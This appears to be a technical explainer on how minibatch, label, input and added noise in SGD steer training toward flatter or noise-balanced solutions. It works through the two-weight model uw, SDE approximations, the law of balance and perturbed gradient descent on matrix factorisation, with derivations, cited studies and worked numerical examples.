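# How Noisy Data and Noisy Gradients Bias Which Solution Training Finds

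## What gradient noise is and how noisy data feeds it

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is a training algorithm's tendency to find some solutions rather than others when nothing in its objective favours them. A neural network usually has far more weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, observes that most of these settings predict badly on new data, yet standard training tends to find ones that predict well. Randomness may explain part of this. It enters training through the small random samples of data used at each step, errors in the labels, and noise that practitioners sometimes add on purpose.

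People often conflate three claims about such noise: that it changes which solution training reaches, that the new solution is flatter or more balanced, and that it predicts better on new data. Each claim needs its own evidence, because noise can lead training to a different solution that is no flatter, and a flatter solution can predict no better than a sharp one.

### A model with many solutions

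The model f(x) = uwx multiplies its input x by two weights, u and w. If every label y equals its input, the model is right whenever uw = 1. Every point (u, w) on that curve, such as (1, 1) or (4, ¼), gives the same function, so the question is which of these points training reaches.

Write θ for all the weights together. Training lowers a loss L(θ), the average over n examples of a per-example loss ℓᵢ(θ). For squared loss, ℓᵢ = ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², where fᵢ is the model's output on example i and yᵢ is the label. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) computes the gradient ∇L, the direction of steepest increase, from all n examples and moves the weights against it by an amount that the step size η controls. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of B examples. Its update is

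θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηξₖ

where the gradient noise ξₖ is the batch gradient minus the full gradient. The noise averages to zero, and its covariance matrix gives its size in each direction of weight space. A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, so that L = 0. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along a direction v of length one.

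Gradient noise does not always affect which solution training finds. In linear regression, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, note that SGD can therefore change the starting weights only by adding a linear combination of the n input vectors. Exactly one interpolating solution can be reached this way, the one closest to the start, and GD and SGD both converge to it. Random changes to the labels would only change the multiples, so the weights would fluctuate around the same point. Noise can change which solution training finds only if the model is nonlinear in its weights, as f = uwx is.

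### Five sources of randomness

Minibatch noise comes from the choice of examples. When the algorithm draws B examples independently, the noise covariance is

(1/B) × [average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ]

so doubling the batch halves the variance. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, give a two-line proof that this noise is zero at interpolation. Per-example losses cannot be negative, so if their average is zero, each of them is zero and sits at its own minimum, where its gradient is zero. Every batch then gives the same answer and the weights stop moving.

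Fresh label noise is random error in the labels that is redrawn at every training step. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, study a regression version that adds or subtracts a fixed amount. *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) uses a classification version that keeps the true label with probability 1 − p and otherwise replaces it with a random other class. This noise persists even when the training loss on the clean labels is zero, because no setting of the weights can fit labels that keep changing.

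Fixed label noise consists of wrong labels that stay the same throughout training. A large enough network can memorise them, and once it has, the training loss and the minibatch noise are both zero. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, warn against confusing this case with fresh label noise. If the model is too small to memorise the wrong labels, the per-example gradients are never all zero at once, so minibatch noise persists. Fixed and fresh label noise are the same when training never repeats an example, because every label error is then new.

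Input noise can also be either fixed or fresh. A network can memorise a blurred photograph that never changes. If training adds new noise to the inputs on each visit, a small shift δ in the input xᵢ moves the output by about ∇ₓfᵢ·δ, which has the same effect on the gradient as a label error of equal size and opposite sign. This noise persists wherever the output depends on the input. For linear regression, Ziyin and colleagues found that noisy inputs give the same covariance as noisy labels, with a more complicated constant in place of the label variance.

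Researchers also add Gaussian noise deliberately. They may add it to the update, so that the weights take an extra random step each time, or use perturbed GD, which evaluates the gradient at randomly shifted weights and applies it to the unshifted ones. Neither method needs errors in the data. The noise doesn't disappear at zero loss, except in perturbed GD where the loss is perfectly flat.

### Label noise follows the curvature of the loss

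For squared loss, a short calculation gives the shape of fresh label noise. Let gᵢ = ∇fᵢ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the weights. The gradient of ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)² is (fᵢ − yᵢ)gᵢ. Add a disturbance e to the label and the gradient becomes

(fᵢ − yᵢ − e)gᵢ = (fᵢ − yᵢ)gᵢ − e·gᵢ

The disturbance contributes −e times the output gradient, whatever the model's current error. Now let the disturbances be independent, with mean zero and variance s². A batch averages B of them. In the covariance, the products of different examples' disturbances average to zero, which leaves B terms of size s² divided by B²:

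label-noise covariance = (s²/B)·G, where G = average of gᵢgᵢᵀ

(The outer product gᵢgᵢᵀ is the matrix of all pairwise products of the entries of gᵢ.) The same matrix G sits inside the Hessian. Differentiating the loss twice gives

H = G + average of (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ

The second term is proportional to the model's errors, so it is zero at interpolation. G then equals H, and the variance of the label noise along a direction v is (s²/B)·vᵀHv, so the noise is largest in the directions where the loss curves most.

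In the two-weight model, the output gradient is x·(w, u). If the average of x² is 1, label noise adds a total variance of (s²/B)(u² + w²) to the gradient. That is 2s²/B at the solution (1, 1) and about 16s²/B at (4, ¼), although the two compute the same function. This noise has no component along the curve of solutions, whose direction at any point is (u, −w), because wu − uw = 0. It takes a separate argument to explain how noise across the curve can produce a slow drift along it, towards flatter solutions.

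The other sources differ in this respect. The table gives the leading-order covariance at an interpolating solution for squared loss, where r² is the variance of a disturbance to an input, a weight or an update. Flat directions are those in which the loss has no curvature.

| Source | Noise covariance at zero training loss | Noise along flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatch sampling | 0 | none |
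| Fresh label noise | (s²/B)·H | none |
| Fixed label noise, memorised | 0 | none |
| Fresh input noise | (r²/B) × average of ‖∇ₓfᵢ‖²gᵢgᵢᵀ | none |
| Gaussian shift of the weights (perturbed GD) | r²H² | none |
| Gaussian noise added to the update | r² in every direction | r² |

Only noise added to the update pushes the weights straight along the valley, so it makes a poor stand-in for SGD.

The label-noise formula needs qualifying because label noise keeps shaking the weights, so they never sit exactly at interpolation and some minibatch noise returns. For linear regression with unlimited data, Ziyin and colleagues give the full covariance of the gradient noise as (1/B)(AΣA + tr(AΣ)A + s²A), where A is the Hessian, Σ is the covariance of the fluctuating weights and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without label noise (s² = 0), the fluctuations die out and all three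 terms vanish. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found the same division in networks that consist only of matrix multiplications. Their noise covariance splits into a term for the mismatch between model and data and a term for label noise. Each component the network learns keeps fluctuating if there is label noise, and otherwise settles at the value noiseless training reaches.

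The more serious qualification is that the covariance of minibatch noise is not generally proportional to the Hessian, although much of the literature assumes it is. At zero loss, the noise vanishes but the Hessian usually does not. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, show that for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the standard justification for proportionality would require infinitely large weights. They did find that the noise aligns strongly with the Hessian. In a convolutional network for small photographs, the average correlation between noise in different Hessian directions was about 0.066, compared with roughly 0.2 for randomly rotated noise. But the size of the noise followed a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2 that varied by layer. The exponent was close to 1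 for squared loss and higher for cross-entropy. Noise is therefore larger where curvature is higher in a fairly wide range of cases, but its covariance is exactly proportional to the Hessian only for fresh label noise under squared loss.

### Two signal-to-noise ratios

Data SNR is the ratio of the strength of the input pattern that predicts the label to the strength of the irrelevant part of the input. In a photograph labeled "dog", the dog is the signal and the background is the noise. Data SNR is a property of the dataset and is fixed before training begins.

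Gradient SNR compares the average gradient with its random variation between batches. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) defines it as the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the total variance of the batch gradients. (Another version, in *Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)* (2023), takes the ratio separately for each weight.) With fresh label noise it is

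gradient SNR = B‖∇L‖² / (M + s²·tr G)

where M is the total variance of the clean per-example gradients. Noisier labels raise the denominator and lower the ratio. So does a smaller batch, through the B in front. Suppose ‖∇L‖² = 1, M = 100 and B = 100, so that the ratio is 1. Label noise that adds another 100 to the denominator brings it down to ½, and halving the batch on clean data does exactly the same. Conversely, full-batch GD on a dataset full of fixed errors has no gradient noise at all, so its gradient SNR is infinite however poor the data. A low gradient SNR is therefore no sign of bad data.

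The ratio also changes during training. Near an interpolating solution, fresh label noise drives the ratio towards zero because the average gradient shrinks while the noise does not. The ratio's reciprocal is closely related to the gradient noise scale from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), which estimates the batch size beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns.

### Sharpness, balance, and lazy and rich training

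Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves at a solution, measured by either the trace of the Hessian or its largest eigenvalue. A solution with low sharpness is called flat. In the two-weight model both measures equal u² + w², so (4, ¼) is about eight times as sharp as (1, 1), even though the two solutions make identical predictions. Sharpness alone therefore does not determine how well a model predicts.

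This comes from a rescaling symmetry in the model: multiplying u by a number and dividing w by it leaves the output unchanged. Many networks have the same symmetry between one layer and the next. Norm balance means that the two linked sets of weights have equal size, here |u| = |w|, which is also the flattest point on the curve uw = 1. Noise balance means that the total gradient noise in the two sets is equal. The two conditions coincide in this small model but can differ in larger ones. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran three algorithms on a model of this form with noisy labels. GD kept u² − w² at its initial value, SGD drove it to zero, and GD with Gaussian noise added to the update drifted without limit.

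In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their starting values, and the network behaves like a fixed kernel method, which is a linear model on features that never change. In the rich regime, the network learns new features. Corlouer and colleagues list network width and the variance of the initial weights among the settings that determine the regime. A lazy network is nearly linear in its weights, and noise cannot select a different solution in linear regression, so most of the effects of noise on the choice of solution should appear in rich training.

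### The stochastic differential equation model

Discrete random steps are awkward to analyse, so most theory replaces SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes continuous motion under a steady force and continuous random shaking:

dθ = −∇L(θ)dt + √((η/B)·C(θ)) dW

C is the noise covariance for a batch of one, including label noise. W is Brownian motion, whose change over a time t is Gaussian with variance t in each direction. If one SGD step takes η units of time, the gradient term moves the weights by −η∇L, and the noise term adds a random change with covariance η·(η/B)·C = η²C/B, which is the covariance of ηξ in the SGD update. The equation therefore matches the mean and covariance of each SGD step, but it treats the noise as Gaussian.

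Step size and batch size enter only through η/B, which acts like a temperature. For fresh label noise, the corresponding strength is ηs²/B. Keeping η/B fixed gives the linear scaling rule, under which the step size should double when the batch size doubles. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the best batch size grew in proportion to the step size, which supports the rule.

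According to Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, a usable SDE must also have noise that spans the same directions as SGD's. In an overparameterised linear model, these are only the directions spanned by the training inputs. An SDE with equal noise in all directions fails this requirement and, like Gaussian noise added to the update, lets the weights diffuse along the valley.

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that, under smoothness conditions, averages of well-behaved functions of the weights differ between SGD and the SDE by at most a constant times η. This guarantee holds over a fixed stretch of time, which is about 1/η steps. Movement among interpolating solutions can take much longer. The convergence theorem of Damian and colleagues needs more than 1/η steps, and its proof follows the discrete updates directly.

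At realistic step sizes the SDE's errors can be large. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) works through a one-dimensional example. When the curvature λ is the same in every batch and the gradient noise has variance d, SGD settles into fluctuations of variance ηd/(λ(2 − ηλ)), while the SDE predicts ηd/(2λ). The true variance is about 5% larger than the prediction at ηλ = 0.1 and double it at ηλ = 1. Beyond ηλ = 2 SGD diverges, but the SDE still predicts a stable equilibrium. Networks under gradient descent typically operate with ηλ close to 2 in the sharpest direction, as *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) points out. That paper's equations for the mean and covariance of the weights reproduce the threshold at ηλ = 2, though they lose accuracy when the weights' distribution becomes strongly non-Gaussian.

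Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, tested the approximation on real networks. They built an algorithm that replaces each SGD step with l steps, each l times smaller and with proportionally amplified noise, and proved that it converges to the SDE as l grows. For an image classifier with batch size 128 and step size 0.8, the algorithm's accuracy curves matched those of SGD. With batch size 1,024 and step size 6.4, which leaves η/B unchanged, the curves no longer matched. For networks with normalisation layers, which are common in image recognition, their theory predicts that the approximation breaks down roughly when the gradient SNR late in training rises above 1. The SDE is therefore most reliable when the noise outweighs the signal, and less reliable with large batches.

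The Gaussian assumption has held up better. When Li and colleagues replaced minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, test accuracy was 89.3%, against 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for GD. Accuracy in that experiment therefore depended on the covariance of the noise but not on the finer shape of its distribution. Some researchers have argued that real gradient noise has heavy tails, with occasional very large jumps, and Huang and Deng describe that dispute as unresolved. The SDE also assumes independent draws, whereas most practical training shuffles the dataset and goes through it without repeats. *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (2025) replaces Brownian motion with a different random process for that reason.

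### What each kind of evidence can establish

Solving a small model exactly can prove that noise changes which solution training finds, and can identify the new one. The result may not carry over to a network with millions of weights, and some of these analyses describe the SDE instead of SGD itself. General theorems cover many architectures at once, but they usually require small steps or a start close to zero loss.

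Experiments that add noise to neural networks can show cause and effect at realistic scale. They show the mechanism less clearly, because added noise also slows the fitting of the training data and makes memorisation harder, and either effect could change test accuracy independently of flatness. Experiments that remove minibatch noise test whether it is necessary for good predictions, but they have to compensate for the other things that change with it, especially the step size and the number of updates. A study would have to vary flatness or balance while holding the rest of training fixed to show that the property itself improves prediction. Rescaling symmetry complicates even this, because it allows sharpness to change while the predictions stay the same.

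## Why noise balances the layers of simple models

In the two-weight model, fresh label noise pushes the weights only across the curve uw = 1, yet SGD with noisy labels drifts along the curve towards (1, 1). This drift follows from a few lines of algebra, and much the same derivation applies to any network with a rescaling symmetry.

### One step with a noisy label

Fix the input at 1, so that the model is f = uw, and let the target be 1. The loss is L = ½(uw − 1)². At each step the label becomes 1 + e, where e is a fresh disturbance with mean zero and variance s². Write ρ = uw − 1 − e for the noisy residual, which is the model's output minus the noisy label. The gradient is ρw for u and ρu for w, so a step of size η gives

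u′ = u − ηρw

w′ = w − ηρu

Now square both lines and subtract. The term −2ηρuw appears in both squares and cancels, which leaves

u′² − w′² = (1 − η²ρ²)(u² − w²)

The identity is exact for every step size and every draw of the noise. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) derives a version for a chain of any number of scalar weights, and *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) builds a detailed theory of the two-weight case on it. The imbalance, u² − w², shrinks in magnitude at every step where ρ is not zero, unless η|ρ| reaches √2, which requires a very large step size or an extreme draw of the noise.

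Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so at (u, w) = (2, 0.5) a disturbance e moves u by 0.5ηe and w by 2ηe. These moves cancel on average, but a random move of typical size d still raises a weight's average square by d². The smaller weight makes the larger moves, so its square grows faster and u² − w² shrinks on average. The ordinary gradient then pulls the pair back to the curve with little further change to u² − w².

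Without noise, ρ is uw − 1, which is zero at every solution. The factor is then 1, and the imbalance stays at whatever value it had when the loss reached zero. Under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, the imbalance never changes. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that, for this model, if the weights start positive and gradient flow converges, the initial value of u² − w² alone determines where it ends. For example, every positive start with u² − w² = 3.75 leads to (2, 0.5).

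### How long balancing takes

In one example, training starts at (2, 0.5) with step size 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The loss is already zero, so gradient descent without noise would not move. If uw stayed at exactly 1, the average of ρ² would be s² = 0.25, and each step would multiply the imbalance by about 1 − 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9975. The imbalance would halve in roughly 277 steps.

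The true time is shorter because the noise also makes uw fluctuate, which enlarges the residuals. Let q = uw − 1 and let λ = u² + w² be the curvature across the valley. For small q, one step gives

q′ ≈ (1 − ηλ)q + ηλe

The fluctuations settle at the variance that this update leaves unchanged, which is ηλs²/(2 − ηλ). Adding the variance of e itself gives the average squared residual:

average of ρ² ≈ s² / (1 − ηλ/2)

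Near (1, 1), where λ = 2, the imbalance therefore shrinks by a fraction η²s²/(1 − η) per step. Hofmann derives this finite-step rate for small noise close to balance. In the example it equals 0.00278, so the imbalance halves in about 250 steps. Continuous-time theories omit the factor 1/(1 − η), which speeds up balancing by about 11% at a step size of 0.1 and doubles the rate at 0.5. Hofmann's simulations matched the formula closely, but they used noise of 0.01 to 0.08, so the numbers for a standard deviation of 0.5 are rougher.

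At (2, 0.5) the curvature is higher and the fluctuations are larger, so the first halving takes only about 230 steps. The table continues the example with values from the same formula at points along the curve.

| Imbalance u² − w² | Weights (u, w) | Hessian trace | Steps from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | (2.00, 0.50) | 4.25 | 0 |
| 1.88 | (1.52, 0.66) | 2.74 | about 230 |
| 0.94 | (1.25, 0.80) | 2.21 | about 470 |
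| 0.47 | (1.12, 0.89) | 2.05 | about 720 |
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 | approached, never reached |

At zero loss the Hessian trace is u² + w², which equals √((u² − w²)² + 4), so a smaller imbalance always means a flatter solution in this model. The trace falls from 4.25 to its minimum of 2, while the function at the centre of the fluctuations stays the same. The noise has therefore made the solution flatter without improving its predictions. In the short run it makes them worse, because near (1, 1) the product uw keeps fluctuating around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.17 until someone lowers the noise or the step size.

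Balancing slows sharply as steps get smaller, because its rate depends on η². At a step size of 0.001, halving the imbalance with the same noise would take about 2.8 million steps. This is why theories that treat u² − w² as fixed can still describe real training. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that, while gradients stay bounded, SGD changes such a conserved quantity by at most a constant times η² times the number of steps. The constants stayed small in its experiments, so the quantity was roughly conserved. This agrees with the label-noise result, since the bound stops being useful after about 1/η² steps, which is also how long label noise takes to balance the weights.

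Ginsburg divides such training into an "optimization" phase, in which the weights approach the set of solutions, and a "regularization" phase, in which they move along it. His continuous-time equations for noisy training show no balancing, unlike the SDE theory below, because he lets the step size go to zero and drops every term of order η², including the one that balances the weights. An SDE keeps the variance that noise adds per unit of time, so it retains the balancing at rate ηs².

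Balancing also affects whether training is lazy or rich. A very unequal pair such as (10, 0.1) behaves almost like a linear model, because a tiny change in the small weight can fit the data while the large weight hardly moves. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* that label noise moves the training of wider two-layer linear networks from the lazy regime to the rich one.

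### Large steps balance weights without noise

The identity requires a persistent residual, which can arise without randomness. If the step is too large for the curvature, gradient descent repeatedly overshoots the bottom of the valley, landing on the opposite side each time. Each swing produces a non-zero ρ and shrinks the imbalance.

A solution on the curve is stable only when ηλ is below 2. Hofmann gives an example with a step size of 0.6, for which the highest stable curvature is 3.33. Training begins very close to a solution with imbalance 3.2, whose curvature is 3.77. The residual alternates in sign and grows, the imbalance falls, and the curvature falls with it. Once the curvature is low enough, the oscillations die out and the weights stop at an imbalance of about 2.15 and a curvature of about 2.9, well inside the stable region but still some way from balance. With label noise, they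 would have continued to the balanced solution at (1, 1).

Above a step size of 1, no solution is stable, because even (1, 1) has curvature 2. For step sizes between 1 and about 1.24, gradient descent can settle into a steady alternation between two points with u = w, but the loss then never reaches zero. Near this cycle, every two steps multiply the imbalance by 3 − 2η. At a step size of 1.1, the imbalance halves in about six steps, compared with hundreds in the noisy example above.

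Vardi cites proofs that gradient descent with large steps is similarly biased towards balanced layers when it trains linear networks or factorises matrices. Researchers who find balanced layers after training with large steps therefore have to rule out oscillation before they can attribute the balance to noise.

### Perturbed gradient descent and matrix factorisation

Perturbed GD, which evaluates the gradient at randomly shifted weights, balances a model in a different way. *Noisy Gradient Descent Converges to Flat Minima for Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyses it on the task of writing a matrix M as a product of two smaller ones. In the simplest case M has rank one, so M = u\*v\*ᵀ for two vectors, which the paper takes to have length one. The algorithm looks for vectors x and y with xyᵀ = M. This is the two-weight model with vectors in place of numbers,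 and it has the same rescaling symmetry.

On average, perturbed GD descends a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over all the random shifts. In the two-weight model, let the shifts a and b be independent with mean zero and variance r². The shifted residual is

(u + a)(w + b) − 1 = (uw − 1) + ub + wa + ab

Every cross term in its square averages to zero, so the smoothed loss is

½(uw − 1)² + (r²/2)(u² + w²) + r⁴/2

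The last term is a constant. The middle term is the same penalty on the size of the weights that weight decay, a common technique, adds on purpose. It also equals r²/2 times the Hessian trace at a solution, so the noise in effect penalizes sharpness. Among the points with uw = 1, the penalty is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The penalty also pulls uw slightly below 1. The exact minimum is at u = w = √(1 − r²), so the model ends with uw = 1 − r².

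Label noise adds no such penalty. Averaging ½(uw − 1 − e)² over e gives the original loss plus the constant s²/2, so label noise leaves the average gradient unchanged and balances the weights only through the η² term in the identity. The penalty multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2ηr² at each step. With equal noise variances and a step size of 0.1, perturbed GD balances the weights about twenty times as fast as label noise.

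**The noise ratio sets the norm ratio.** The two shifts need not be equally large. In the vector problem, let N₁ and N₂ be the average squared lengths of the shifts to x and y. The same expansion gives the penalty ½(N₂‖x‖² + N₁‖y‖²). Noise in y costs more when x is long, because x multiplies it, so each vector pays for the noise in the other. At the lowest point of the penalty along the set of solutions,

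‖x‖² / ‖y‖² = N₁ / N₂

Equal noise on the two factors leads to the norm-balanced solution, in which they have equal lengths, while unequal noise leads to a predictable imbalance.

Liu and colleagues measure how badly shaped the valley is with the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest one that is not zero. At the solution (αu\*, v\*/α) it equals

max(α⁴, α⁻⁴) + 1

which is 2 at the balanced solution and 17 when α = 2. Near an unbalanced solution, a small shift in the weights therefore causes a large change in the gradient, and the algorithm can't rest there.

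The convergence proof divides training into three phases. In the first, noise moves the weights away from the saddle point at zero, where the gradient vanishes but the loss is not at a minimum. In the second, the ordinary gradient dominates and drives the loss close to zero, much as in noiseless training. In the third, the gradient is so small that the noise dominates and slowly equalises the lengths of x and y.

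The theorem covers noise of equal total variance σ² in the two vectors. For any target error ε and any failure probability δ, it allows a small enough σ and η such that, from any starting point, x and y come within ε of the balanced solution (up to a shared sign) with probability at least 1 − δ. This takes on the order of

(1/(ησ²)) · log(1/η) · log(1/δ)

steps, and the weights then stay close until about 1/η² steps have passed. Apart from the logarithms, the time agrees with the rate 2ηr² from the scalar calculation. The guarantee is mainly qualitative, since one part of the proof needs a step size of order σ¹² and the constants are unspecified.

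The experiments worked with much more ordinary settings. Liu and colleagues factorised a 20 × 30 matrix of rank one, with a step size of 0.01, and repeated each experiment 100 times:

- With equal noise, perturbed GD ended at balanced solutions whether the initial weights were small (standard deviation 0.01) or larger (0.1). Plain GD ended near balance from small weights, but its norm ratio varied widely from the larger ones.
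- When the step size for x was half that for y, GD ended with ‖x‖/‖y‖ near √0.5, or about 0.71. Perturbed GD still balanced the two.
- With half as much total noise in x as in y and equal step sizes, perturbed GD ended at a norm ratio of √0.5, as the rule predicts.

A run on the two-weight problem shows the second and third phases separately. Training started at (3, 5), with noise of standard deviation 0.05. For the first 30 to 40 steps, perturbed GD and GD behaved alike, and the weights became much less equal, with the ratio u²/w² falling from 0.36 to about 0.004. The conservation law accounts for this fall, because the initial imbalance is −16 and the point on uw = 1 with that imbalance has a ratio of 0.004. GD stopped there, while perturbed GD stayed near the curve and the noise moved it along until the ratio reached 1.

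Some of the results also hold for matrices of higher rank. Liu and colleagues prove that every minimum of the smoothed loss is balanced, and that the noise lowers each singular value of the product (the strength of one of its independent components) by the same amount. They give no bound on the number of steps in this case, but their experiments with rank-10 matrices also reached balanced solutions.

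The experiment with unequal step sizes shows another difference between perturbed GD and label noise. Perturbed GD descends a fixed smoothed loss, whose minimum does not depend on the step sizes. Label noise acts through the steps themselves. If u and w have separate step sizes η₁ and η₂, the earlier algebra gives u²/w² = η₁/η₂ under label noise, so unequal steps produce unequal weights. This matters for Adam, a widely used algorithm that sets a separate step size for each weight. In a matrix-factorisation experiment with label noise, *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) found that Adam finished with a larger Hessian trace than SGD on identical data and noise, but a smaller sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

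### The law of balance

The cancellation in the two-weight model comes from its rescaling symmetry, so it applies far more widely. Let u and w now be whole vectors of weights, and suppose that multiplying u by any positive number and dividing w by it leaves the loss on every example unchanged. The derivative of the loss along this rescaling must then be zero. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients with respect to u and w on some batch, this means

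u·g₁ = w·g₂

One SGD step changes ‖u‖² by −2η u·g₁ + η²‖g₁‖², and it changes ‖w‖² by the corresponding amount. The terms in η cancel in the difference, whichever batch the algorithm draws:

change in ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² = η²(‖g₁‖² − ‖g₂‖²)

Ordinarily, the random part of a gradient step makes any quantity wander. Here its first-order effect is zero every time, so what remains is a steady drift. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin and colleagues prove the continuous-time version, which they call the law of balance:

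d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = (η/B)(N_u − N_w)

N_u and N_w are the total gradient noise in the two sets of weights for a batch of one example, and B is the batch size. The Brownian motion in the SDE drops out of the equation for the imbalance, leaving an ordinary differential equation with no random term of its own.

The law corrects itself. If u has more gradient noise than w, then ‖u‖² grows relative to ‖w‖². Making u longer and w shorter reduces the gradient with respect to u and increases the gradient with respect to w, so the noise evens out. For any given pair of vectors, noise balance holds at exactly one rescaling, the one that multiplies u by (N_u/N_w)^¼ and divides w by the same number. (It can lie at infinity if one of the two noises is always zero.)

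When each layer has a single weight, N_u is proportional to w² and N_w to u², so noise balance and norm balance coincide. The imbalance then decays exponentially at a rate of η/B times the variance of the loss's derivative with respect to the product uw. For label noise, this gives the earlier rate of η²s² per step, without the finite-step correction. Weaker noise delays balance but never prevents it, provided training runs long enough. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that one cannot treat SGD as GD with a small correction over long training runs.

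For vectors, the layers can have balanced noise without having equal norms, and the same paper demonstrates this in a nonlinear network. Its two-layer ReLU network had 20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs. A ReLU neuron passes positive values on unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, which gives it a rescaling symmetry between its incoming and outgoing weights. The labels were the inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. During training, the noise terms for the two layers converged to the same value, while the norms of the layers became close but not equal. This matches the theory, which predicts equal noise terms but only puts bounds on the ratio of the norms.

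Gaussian noise added directly to the update does not balance the layers, because it isn't constrained by the symmetry. Suppose we add independent noise of variance r² to u and w in the two-weight model. To first order, the imbalance changes by 2u times one random number minus 2w times another, and nothing makes the two terms cancel. The average imbalance stays the same, but its variance grows by about 4r²(u² + w²) per step. Near (1, 1), label noise in the earlier example moves each weight by about 0.05 per step. Independent noise of that size would give an initially balanced pair a typical imbalance of more than 2 within 250 steps, about the time label noise takes to halve an imbalance. Ziyin and colleagues observed this unlimited drift for GD with added noise.

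Minibatch noise is zero at interpolation, when the network fits every training example exactly. N_u and N_w are then both zero, so balancing stops, whatever the norms are. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that this limit hardly matters for large language models, which have too much training text to fit exactly. It matters a good deal for a small network on a small, clean dataset, where fresh label noise or data augmentation would have to supply the noise.

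### Balance in deeper networks

The 2024 paper extends the law to a family of symmetries that includes rescaling. It proves that, unless the noise is zero throughout, each set of equivalent solutions contains a single point where the drift stops, called the noise equilibrium, and that the drift leads towards it. The starting point therefore stops mattering in the directions of the symmetry, whereas GD without noise keeps its initial imbalance. The speed of the drift is proportional to η/B, so when η/B is small, the network fits the data before moving towards equilibrium, as in the two-phase descriptions above.

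Ziyin and colleagues note that full-batch GD with a finite step obeys the same theorem, because the η² term exists even without randomness. In practice, they found the equilibrium much easier to reach with SGD. This is because, as in the two-weight model, the residuals usually shrink to zero under GD but not when there is noise.

In a deep linear network, which only multiplies matrices together, the theorem gives an explicit equilibrium in which all the intermediate layers have the same norm, while the norms of the first and last layers depend on the inputs and the label noise. Linear networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, followed this pattern whether their layers started with equal norms or randomly different ones. Two-layer networks with tanh neurons lack the exact symmetry, but SGD still brought their internal representations close to the predicted equilibrium,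 while GD did not.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, arrive at the same balance from a different starting point. They replace SGD with smooth descent on a modified loss, which to first order in the step size is

L + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient)

A rescaling leaves L unchanged but alters the second term, so the modified loss favours one solution in each equivalent set. For a ReLU network with weight decay of strength γ, every minimum of the modified loss satisfies

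η(Gᵢ − Gⱼ) = 4γ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)

for any two layers i and j, where G is the average squared length of a layer's batch gradient and W is its weight matrix. Without weight decay, the gradients of all layers have equal size. As the step size goes to zero, the weights have equal norms instead. A network trained with both ends up between the two. The same relation holds for the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron.

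They tested this on a two-layer ReLU network that learned to copy another network's outputs on MNIST images. The balance between neurons and between layers improved as the gradient term fell, and neither was related to the training loss. This separates balancing from learning the task, though a correlation during training is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the noise.

### When noise balance makes a solution sharper

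In the two-weight model, the noise-balanced, norm-balanced and flattest solutions are all the point (1, 1). In larger models they can be three different points, and SGD goes to the noise-balanced one.

A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to show this. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and each correct output equals the matching input. The first output's label noise has variance 1 and the second's has variance φ. Suppose that hidden unit 2 serves only output 2, with incoming weight w₂ and outgoing weight u₂, so that u₂w₂ = 1. The unit's outgoing connections receive noise from both outputs, even though the connection to output 1 has weight zero, because every gradient includes the error of the output it leads to. The incoming connections receive only the noise that passes back through u₂, which comes from output 2. The total noise is (1 + φ)w₂²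 in the outgoing connections and 2φu₂² in the incoming ones. Setting the two equal gives

w₂² / u₂² = 2φ / (1 + φ)

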